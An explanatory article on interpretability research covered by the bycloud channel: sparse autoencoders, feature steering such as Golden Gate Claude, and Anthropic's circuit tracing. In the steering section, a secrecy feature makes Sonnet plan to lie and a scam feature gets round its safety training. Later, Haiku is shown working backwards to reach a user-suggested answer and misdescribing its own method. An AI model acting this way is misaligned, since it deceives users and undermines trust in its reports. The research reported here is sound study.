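# bycloud's YouTube videos on interpretability research, from sparse autoencoders to circuit tracing

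## 2023: the channel and its first video on reading a model's features

bycloud is a YouTube channel that explains artificial intelligence research, mostly papers on large language models, in short videos full of memes. A few of its videos deal with mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to work out the computations inside a trained neural network. Engineers do not write those computations by hand. Training produces them as millions or billions of numbers, and a developer can inspect every number without learning why the model gave a particular answer. The channel's first video on the subject came out in autumn 2023. That October Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for splitting a small model's internal activity into parts that people could name.

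### The channel and its interpretability videos

The oldest uploads, from 2020, are mostly demonstrations of image tools that do things such as restore faces, colourise photographs or animate a portrait, and usually run three to five minutes. Language models gradually became the main subject from 2023. Since then, the typical upload has explained a paper or a new model in roughly nine to fifteen minutes, with titles such as "Mamba Might Just Make LLMs 1000x Cheaper..." and "A Slightly Technical Breakdown of DeepSeek-R1". *youtube channels* (2026), a compiled guide to AI and programming channels, listed bycloud with about 185,000 subscribers in April 2026 and classed it as a weekly source of short technical digests. The guide also mentions a newsletter, AI Timeline, and a search engine for papers. An unsigned wiki entry, *bycloud*, describes further videos on transformer architecture and fine-tuning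 methods.

Among well over a hundred uploads up to May 2025, two have titles that are plainly about interpretability. "Reading AI's Mind - Mechanistic Interpretability Explained [Anthropic Research]" lasts 9:21. "I Am The Golden Gate Bridge & Why That's Important." lasts 11:37 and dates from 2024, the year of Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude demonstration. Two titles from spring 2025 mention Anthropic and reasoning models, a related subject: "Anthropic found a "terrifying" consequence of adding reasoning to AI" (6:53) and "Anthropic Just Proved Reasoning AIs Would Silently Cheat" (10:22).

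bycloud uploaded "Reading AI's Mind" between a first look at GPT-4 with vision and a video on OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman, which dates it to about October or November 2023. The title mentions Anthropic but no specific paper, though the timing fits *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on October 4. No transcript, captions or description of the video has been found, so its analogies, omissions and verdict on the result are unknown. The paper and another popular account of it from the same autumn show what a nine-minute video had to explain.

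### Why single neurons are hard to read

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers contain neurons, each of which produces one number, its activation, for each token. The obvious way to read such a network is to collect the texts on which a neuron's activation is high and look for what they share. For example, a neuron whose activation was high only on text about dogs would be a dog detector.

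Most neurons in small language models fail this test. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. An older standard example is a neuron in an image model that was active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

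The leading explanation in 2023 was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mix of neurons, that tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post about the paper, illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", 1 and 0.5 mean "apple", and so on around a pentagon. But "dog" and "heart" together can add up to something that looks like "apple", so the scheme is useful only when few concepts are present at the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel paper on the same method, states that interference cancels the gain from packing features together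 unless they are rare enough.

A neuron can become polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Their example is a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Anthropic's researchers had tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic, so they turned to separating the features of a model after training.

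### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active features out of a large set. It has two parts. The encoder takes the vector of neuron activations, x, and computes a strength for every feature:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, to give a reconstruction:

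x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make one quantity small, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

An example with two neurons and three features shows what the penalty does. Suppose the feature for legal text points along (1, 0), cookery along (0, 1) and Korean text along (0.6, 0.8); the labels are invented. Neuron 1 is then active on legal and Korean text and neuron 2 on cookery and Korean text, so both look polysemantic. Suppose also that a token produces the activations (1.2, 1.6), the offsets are zero, and the encoder's weights for the three features are (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's sums are −0.4, −0.2 and 2.0. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, leaving only "Korean" active, at strength 2. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 2, which reproduces (1.2,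 1.6) exactly. With λ set to 0.1, this answer compares with some others as follows.

| Legal | Cookery | Korean | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

"Some law and some cookery" rebuilds the activations just as well as "Korean" does, so only the penalty gives the single-feature explanation a lower loss. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the feature's strength. The loss is lowest at 1.95 instead of the true value of 2, because the lower strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

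Training the autoencoder produces numbered directions, which people or another language model name afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is active. Bricken and colleagues had no single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, so they relied on a mix of signs, including reconstruction error, how often features fired and whether the features made sense on inspection. They avoided stronger algorithms for the same mathematical problem, partly out of concern that these might recover features the model itself cannot use.

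### What Anthropic found in 512 neurons

Anthropic studied a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, which is about as simple as a model with an MLP layer can be. The team recorded the layer's activations on 8 billion tokens and used them to train autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the analysis concerns one set of 4,096 features, of which 168 never fired on the texts examined and another 292 fired less than once in a million tokens.

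The paper's most careful evidence concerns a handful of features that the researchers chose because they were easy to check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises to 98% when the feature is strongly active and drops to 25% at its faintest activations, so only the stronger activations reliably indicate Arabic. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a search through single neurons would have missed the feature. Two interventions showed that the feature affects the model's output. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers made the model produce Arabic script. The interventions are useful evidence because the autoencoder learns only from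 activations, without information about how features affect the output. The researchers also trained a second model from a different random start, and its autoencoder produced a closely matching feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

The evidence is thinner for the typical feature. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw samples ranging from weak to strong activations, because many polysemantic neurons look interpretable when a rater sees only their strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The gap is wide, but it rests on one person's judgement of 162 features and neurons. Features also did better in an automated test, though by a smaller margin. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature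 or neuron, then used it to predict which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

Bricken and colleagues also tested how much of the layer the features account for. They replaced the neurons' real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Its predictions worsened by 21% as much as they would if the layer were deleted, so by this measure the 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest autoencoder, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. The researchers warn against reading much into such figures because they expect a long tail of rare features, in which each further gain takes more features than the last.

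The Astral Codex Ten post, a popular account of these results, is accurate on the main idea but gets some details wrong. Its example of a feature for "God", which raises the probability of "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla", is better than most in the paper. Jermyn scored 412 activation ranges across those 162 neurons and features, but the post says the team graded 412 neurons and features. A more consequential error involves a feature for the word "the" in mathematical text, which splits in a bigger set of features into separate ones for machine learning, complex analysis and abstract algebra. The researchers got this split by giving the autoencoder more features while keeping the model the same, so the number of concepts they find in a model depends partly on a setting they choose. The post attributes the split to bigger AIs. Its subtitle is "Inside every AI is a bigger AI, trying to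 get out", while the paper leaves open whether a network is really made of features or whether features are a convenient description of it.

Astral Codex Ten's later account, *The Story So Far*, is much less enthusiastic. It describes how, by 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different features from the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague on closer inspection. A "God" feature might activate on any awe-inspiring passage, or on text with no visible connection to religion.

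### Neurons looked at again in 2026

The case for autoencoders began from the premise that single neurons are unreadable, and in late 2026 several researchers challenged it. One of them, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that premise by co-writing the early work on the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread that evidence. The original demonstration of superposition showed a car feature that appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The hypothesis requires a later part of the network to read that combination back out, and Cammarata argues that none does. On this account, an old architecture and weak tools caused most of the mess in the image model's last layer. After ordinary modern improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99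 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so each neuron counts twice. Cammarata thinks much of what looks like a jumble can be explained by how a neuron developed. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. The 90% figure is rough because it comes from preliminary audits and, Cammarata says, depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as "one thing".

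A different measurement supports a similar conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The texts that activate this neuron would look unrelated, but its contribution is the same each time. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. Neurons do fire on unrelated inputs, as observed in 2023, but this result weakens the inference that they are therefore meaningless.

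The old and new results also come from very different models, so both can be right about the models they describe. Jermyn's zeros come from a one-layer network that had only 512 neurons for all the text it had to predict. The 2026 studies used models with billions of parameters and much better tools, including AI agents that run experiments on individual neurons. In 2023 it was common to conclude that any network has to go through an autoencoder before anyone can read it, and that general conclusion no longer holds.

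How far the revision goes is still in dispute. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the parts of a Qwen model they studied, and its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. They also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within that limit, but the absolute number grows, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning, explaining one token in the largest model would involve hundreds of thousands of them. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

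Neurons and trained tools perform fairly similarly in practical use. In Shone and Dunlap's *Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

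## 2024: Golden Gate Claude and what changing a feature shows

bycloud uploaded "I Am The Golden Gate Bridge & Why That's Important." just before a video on the launch of Stable Diffusion 3, which dates it to about June 2024. The title matches a demonstration from late May, when Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the bridge. Neither this video nor a later one about controlling AI's ideology has an available transcript, captions or description, so the reason behind the word "important" is unknown.

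The demonstration could be taken to show that a feature inside the model correlates with a concept, that changing the feature changes what the model writes, or that researchers therefore understand the model. It is also unknown which of these claims the video makes. Anthropic's research gives good evidence of correlation and changed behaviour for the features it examined closely, but falls well short of showing that anyone understands the model.

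### Features in a commercial model

The 2023 work on a one-layer model left open whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. They expected to find abstract concepts there, and the residual stream takes less compute to work with than an MLP layer.

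On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million that did.

One feature in that autoencoder responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The team gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The Arabic feature from 2023 could have worked by recognising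 an alphabet, but shared spelling can't explain why the bridge feature responds to Greek, Russian and photographs.

Templeton and colleagues tested a feature for code errors on different inputs to narrow down what it responds to. They first noticed it on a Python function with a variable misspelled as "rihgt". It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on spelling mistakes in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector, and it fired on division by zero, which involves no typo. They concluded that it represents a broad range of code errors, though probably not all of them.

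### How to hold a feature at a high value

These observations show only what a feature responds to. To find out what it does, the researchers used feature steering, which sets a feature higher or lower than it would naturally be. They call this "clamping" the feature.

The autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ of the activations x is never perfect, so the researchers keep the error, x − x̂. They overwrite the strength of one feature with a chosen number c, rebuild the activations with that number in place, and add the error back. The next layer receives the result instead of the original activations. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, so the whole procedure amounts to

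x′ = x + (c − f)d

where f is the strength the feature would have had and d is its direction. The model's weights stay the same. The researchers repeat the step at every token, including those in the user's question.

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose the activations at some token are (1.0, 0.5), and the autoencoder rebuilds them as (0.9, 0.6) without using the bridge feature, leaving an error of (0.1, −0.1). Suppose also that the bridge feature points along (0.6, 0.8), and its highest activation on ordinary text is 2. Clamping it to ten times that maximum adds 20 × (0.6, 0.8), or (12, 16), to the reconstruction and the error, so the next layer receives (13.0, 16.5). This total still includes the original activations, but the bridge feature's contribution is much larger.

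In the paper, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. Interesting effects usually required values outside a feature's natural range. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, while steering changes just one. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

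The procedure adds the error back, so the steered model keeps whatever the autoencoder did not capture, which is why it can still write fluent English. Successful steering is therefore no evidence that the autoencoder has captured most of what the model is doing.

### The 24-hour demonstration

Anthropic put the steered model, Golden Gate Claude, on its public website for 24 hours the week the paper came out. According to Anthropic, if you asked the model how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If you asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. If you asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge. When Willison asked for pet pelican names in *Golden Gate Claude*, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension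 cables".

Anthropic stressed that the model had received no extra training and was not following a hidden instruction to play a bridge. It called the method "a precise, surgical change". That description fits the intervention, which alters the activations along a single direction, but the effect was broad, with the bridge turning up in answers to most questions.

Nobody could have told from the replies alone whether they came from a feature or from an instruction to mention the bridge at every opportunity. The experiment has scientific value because, as with the Arabic feature in 2023, researchers named the feature before they changed it. They then activated it in conversations where it would otherwise have been inactive, and the behaviour matched the name.

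Changing the code-error feature also changed Sonnet's behavior in both directions. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, Sonnet reported an error that did not exist. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have had without the bug. With a small change to the prompt, Sonnet also rewrote the code correctly, though this result depended heavily on the exact wording.

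Templeton and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on features related to safety:

- A feature for insecure code, at five times its maximum, made Sonnet write a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security hole.
- A feature for scam emails could make it write one, which its safety training would normally prevent.
- A feature for secrecy made it plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.
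- A feature for inner conflict had the opposite effect on honesty. Sonnet normally claimed that it could "forget" a word on request, but with this feature at twice its maximum it revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

The researchers were not surprised that such features exist, since the training text is full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots. They also distinguish between a model knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying. They say the paper does not show that any of these features is useful for safety.

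### What the bridge feature usually responds to

The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" comes from the texts on which the feature is most active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (Aizi, 2024) objects that those texts are unrepresentative, and compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Anthropic had asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations by how well the text fitted the description. On the median text where the feature was active, the rating was "irrelevant". Aizi estimated by eye from Anthropic's chart that the description fits only very strong activations, which make up less than 10% of the total.

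The objection matters most to anyone who wants to use features as alarms. A system that shut down whenever the code-error feature was active would stop constantly on text without errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let some real errors through.

A co-author of Aizi's replied under the post that activations should be weighted by their strength, because removing weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions. For example, if 10% of a feature's activations had strength 0.9 and the other 90% had strength 0.1, the strong ones would be a small minority by count but half of the total by strength. Templeton and colleagues likewise argue that the largest activations matter most for behaviour, and suggest that some of the weak ones reflect related ideas or flaws in the autoencoder. But weak activations may still take part in other computations that the feature's name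 does not describe.

Golden Gate Claude cannot settle this argument, because Anthropic held the feature far above any level found in ordinary text, and the objection is about activations at around a tenth of the natural maximum or lower. The demonstration supports the feature's name at high strengths, where Aizi accepts it.

Aizi raised two further doubts. Of 22 safety-related features that Anthropic listed from the smallest autoencoder, Aizi could match only seven to features listed from the largest, and took this as a sign that the method finds features inconsistently. This is weak evidence because, as another commenter pointed out, Anthropic's lists were probably incomplete. The second doubt was about single neurons. For 82% of the features they checked, Templeton and colleagues found no neuron with a correlation above 0.3, and they concluded that neurons could not replace features. Aizi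 noted that 0.3 is far above chance, since a simulation with random data stayed below 0.02. Both readings are reasonable. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in a feature, which is too little to infer the feature from one neuron, but it does suggest that individual neurons carry some of the same information. The 2026 work on neurons makes this overlap look more important than it did at the time.

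### Anthropic's test on social bias

Five months later, Anthropic tested whether steering can make a useful change without making something else worse, which is harder to judge than whether a model is talking about a bridge. bycloud's 8:20 video "Forcefully controlling AI's ideology doesn't really work... (yet?)" came out around the same time, in late 2024. Its title would suit the study, but it is unconfirmed whether the video covers it.

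Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers tested each feature at nine settings between −20 and 20. They measured 11 types of social bias with multiple-choice questions and used two standard tests of general and medical knowledge to see whether steering damaged the model's abilities.

The model's knowledge scores held up fairly well for all 29 features when the steering setting was between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. If these settings use the same units as the earlier paper, the tenfold setting for the Golden Gate Bridge feature is outside the range, so a model steered that hard is probably worse at ordinary tasks.

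Within the range, some features did roughly what their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-abortion answers much more often, and a feature for left-wing ideology had the opposite effect. Other results were harder to predict. Raising the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature specifically about immigration increased it by only 3.9 points. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily activate on text about age.

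Anthropic explains that a feature's label comes from the texts that activate it, and its effect on the output may not match. A feature that is active when people discuss discrimination might make a model avoid discrimination, or it might make the model relate every question to group differences. The researchers thought something like the second possibility might explain the gender result. The bridge feature's label and effect happened to agree, so it is weaker evidence about features in general.

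Features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives worked best, reducing bias scores in all nine categories of the main bias test. The multiple-perspectives feature didn't make the model less accurate on that test, and at a setting of 5 it cut the age bias score by 17%. These results are promising, but the study was small and noisy. It covered 29 features out of millions, and the researchers estimated each answer from ten samples. They also steered the model while it read the question, so some of the effects may come from a distorted reading of it.

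### Steering compared with a prompt

The obvious alternative to steering is to prompt the model. In a preliminary comparison on the abortion and immigration questions, Anthropic found that prompts had on-target and off-target effects similar to those of steering. This is a weak result for steering, because prompting needs no autoencoder or access to the model's activations.

Later work was even less favourable. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of making two of Google's open Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their replies. Prompting beat every other method tested, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Part of the problem seems to be the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, found that the features that best detect a concept in the input are rarely the ones that best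 produce it in the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, which brought it level with methods trained on labelled examples.

For most practical purposes, a prompt is the better way to get a model to talk about bridges. Steering is more useful as an experiment, because it tests whether a particular internal quantity influences the model's behaviour, whereas a prompt shows only that the model can be made to behave in some way.

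### How much of Sonnet the features explain

Researchers would need far more than a collection of working examples to claim that they understand the model. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. More common concepts were more likely to have features. As a rule of thumb, an autoencoder needs about a billion live features before it is likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining broader ones. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, though someone looking for a "New York City" feature would not find it.

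The researchers thought that even the one layer they studied might contain orders of magnitude more features than they had found. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would probably take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. They also couldn't tell when the list was complete, or whether a complete list exists. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

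A list of features would also leave out how the model uses them together. Templeton and colleagues began to study this with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They switched off the active features one at a time and measured how much each had raised the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which looks very much like the steps of the inference. When the question was about the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered but the California feature hardly did.

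The most active features would have been a poor guide to this reasoning. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and just three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. When they ran the same analysis on some other prompts, they found little besides features for the input or the output, possibly because the intermediate steps took place in layers they had not examined.

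## 2025 and 2026: circuit tracing and whether models say how they reason

The Kobe Bryant example had left open how a model's features work together to produce an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on that question, introducing circuit tracing, a method of mapping which features influenced which others on one prompt and then testing the map by intervention. A week later another Anthropic team published a study of whether a reasoning model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, mentions what decided the answer.

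### bycloud's coverage

No title among bycloud's uploads up to 17 May 2025 mentions circuit tracing. Two of the videos are about Anthropic and reasoning. The one on a "terrifying" consequence came out just before a video on Meta's Llama 4, so around early April, and the one on silent cheating was online by 14 May. No transcript, captions or description is available for either video, so it is unknown which papers they discuss. No list of uploads after 17 May is available, and bycloud may have covered circuit tracing later.

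An X account that is probably bycloud's listed one of the two March papers, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, among the top research at the end of that month, according to AI News' *>$41B raised today (OpenAI @ 300b, Cursor @ 9.5b, Etched @ 1.5b)* (2025), a digest of AI discussions online. The account recommends AI papers and is called "The AI Timeline", which is also the name of the channel's newsletter and of a series of eleven news videos bycloud made in 2023. The other entries on the list included technical reports on GPT-4o's image generation and Google's Gemma 3. The digest does not mention the companion paper, which explains the method.

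### Replacing part of the model

That companion paper is *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. It starts from a limitation of sparse autoencoders, which can show that a "Texas" feature is active at one place in a model but not what made it active.

A transcoder is a network with sparse features that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. If it succeeds, researchers can replace the layer's neurons with the transcoder's features and follow the computation through those features.

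Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, for example, the prediction is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the feature strengths computed at the first three layers, and each D is a table of learned weights that converts strengths into output. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The links between layers make the resulting maps shorter. Without them, a concept that several layers reinforce would show up as a chain of near-identical features, one per layer.

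The researchers call the model with its MLP layers swapped out a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token only about half the time, because small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore give the replacement the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt. These patterns determine how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. They also use that run to add a correction at every layer and token that cancels the transcoder's error. The replacement's output then exactly matches the original's on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so, like Golden Gate Claude's fluency, it is no evidence that the features are right.

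### From Dallas to Austin

Fixing the attention patterns also makes the direct influence of one feature on another simple to calculate. It is the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and these influences add up to the second feature's total input. An attribution graph shows them as arrows leading from the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the candidate next tokens. The corrections appear as separate "error" nodes, which influence other nodes but remain unexplained.

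Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their simplest case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

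The graph contained both routes from Dallas to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". The other was a direct arrow that bypassed Texas. Features for the words "capital" and "state" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, and this group also promoted "Austin".

A small example with invented numbers shows how the researchers decide what to keep. Suppose "capital" has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the "say a capital" group, while "state" has strength 2 and a weight of 0.25. Their influences are 2 and 0.5, or 80% and 20% of the group's input. Suppose also Texas gets all its input from Dallas, and "Austin" gets 60% of its input from Texas, 30% from "say a capital" and 10% directly from Dallas. Multiplying the shares along each route gives the following.

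| Route to "Austin" | Share of the input |
|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas → Austin | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 |
| Dallas → Austin | 0.10 |
| capital → say a capital → Austin | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| state → say a capital → Austin | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |

Dallas accounts for 0.70 in total, "capital" for 0.24 and "state" for 0.06, so "state" would be the first of the three to go. A real graph has far too many nodes to do this by hand. If A is the table of all direct shares, then A² holds the shares for routes of two steps, A³ for three, and so on, and the total influence is

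A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The researchers rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and prune the weakest. They then read the texts on which the remaining features are active, name the features, and group similar ones by hand. "Texas" in the published diagram is such a group.

The graph describes the replacement model, and the original could reach the same answer by other steps. The researchers therefore tested the graph by changing features inside the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, activity in the Texas group fell, but "say a capital" stayed much the same. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" fell and the Texas group stayed much the same. Both results match the arrows in the graph.

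The researchers also swapped the intermediate step. They turned off the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and turned on the California features from a prompt about the state containing Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although the researchers sometimes had to make the new features stronger than usual. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas would not have produced the right capital for each new place. This is better evidence of two-step inference than the Kobe Bryant example, which did not trace the connections between features.

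Some of these features are shared between languages. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlighted the finding that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Haiku used common features for smallness and for opposites, and separate features to produce the answer in the right language.

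### A rhyme and a sum

The best-known result is about poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until it needed a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" at the same point, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", which doesn't rhyme. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

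Arithmetic is more relevant to whether models can report how they reason. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two routes at once. One estimated the rough total and the other calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, notes that written reasoning of this kind resembles what a tutor might say. Haiku had presumably learned the explanation from texts that teach addition, while training produced its actual method separately.

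In another example, the written reasoning comes before the answer, as it does in a chain of thought. The researchers asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4, so the answer was 4. The graph showed that the 0.8 depended on the 4 in the prompt. Haiku had worked backwards to find a cosine that would give the suggested answer. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.78 and the correct answer is 3.

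### How often the method works

The researchers say that these examples are successes. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the published diagrams show only part of what happened in the model, and working out a diagram took a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Some of the failures follow from the design. Because the method takes the attention patterns from the original model, it cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, the graph would omit how the model picked out the right option, which may be most of the computation. Error nodes can also account for so much of the influence that it cannot be traced any further. The method does not show why inactive features stayed inactive, although a model's answer can depend on a feature being suppressed.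 Each graph describes only one prompt, so the Dallas graph does not establish that Haiku answers every question about capitals in two steps.

In May 2025 Anthropic released the tools for use on open models, with a website for exploring the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. That qualifier is justified even for the Dallas prompt, where there is strong evidence that the intermediate step exists and affects the answer, because the model may also do other computation that was not traced.

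Yannic Kilcher, who makes detailed videos about individual papers, covered the *Biology* paper in two parts, on 5 April and 3 May 2025. In the description of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model (Part 2)* (Kilcher, 2025), he promises an in-depth look at Anthropic's "Blog Post" and provides a link, the abstract and the full list of authors. Viewers can therefore check the video against its source, whereas bycloud's two titles from the same weeks name no paper. Kilcher has a reputation for being more sceptical, but the two channels' verdicts cannot be compared without a transcript of these videos.

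### Testing the chain of thought from outside

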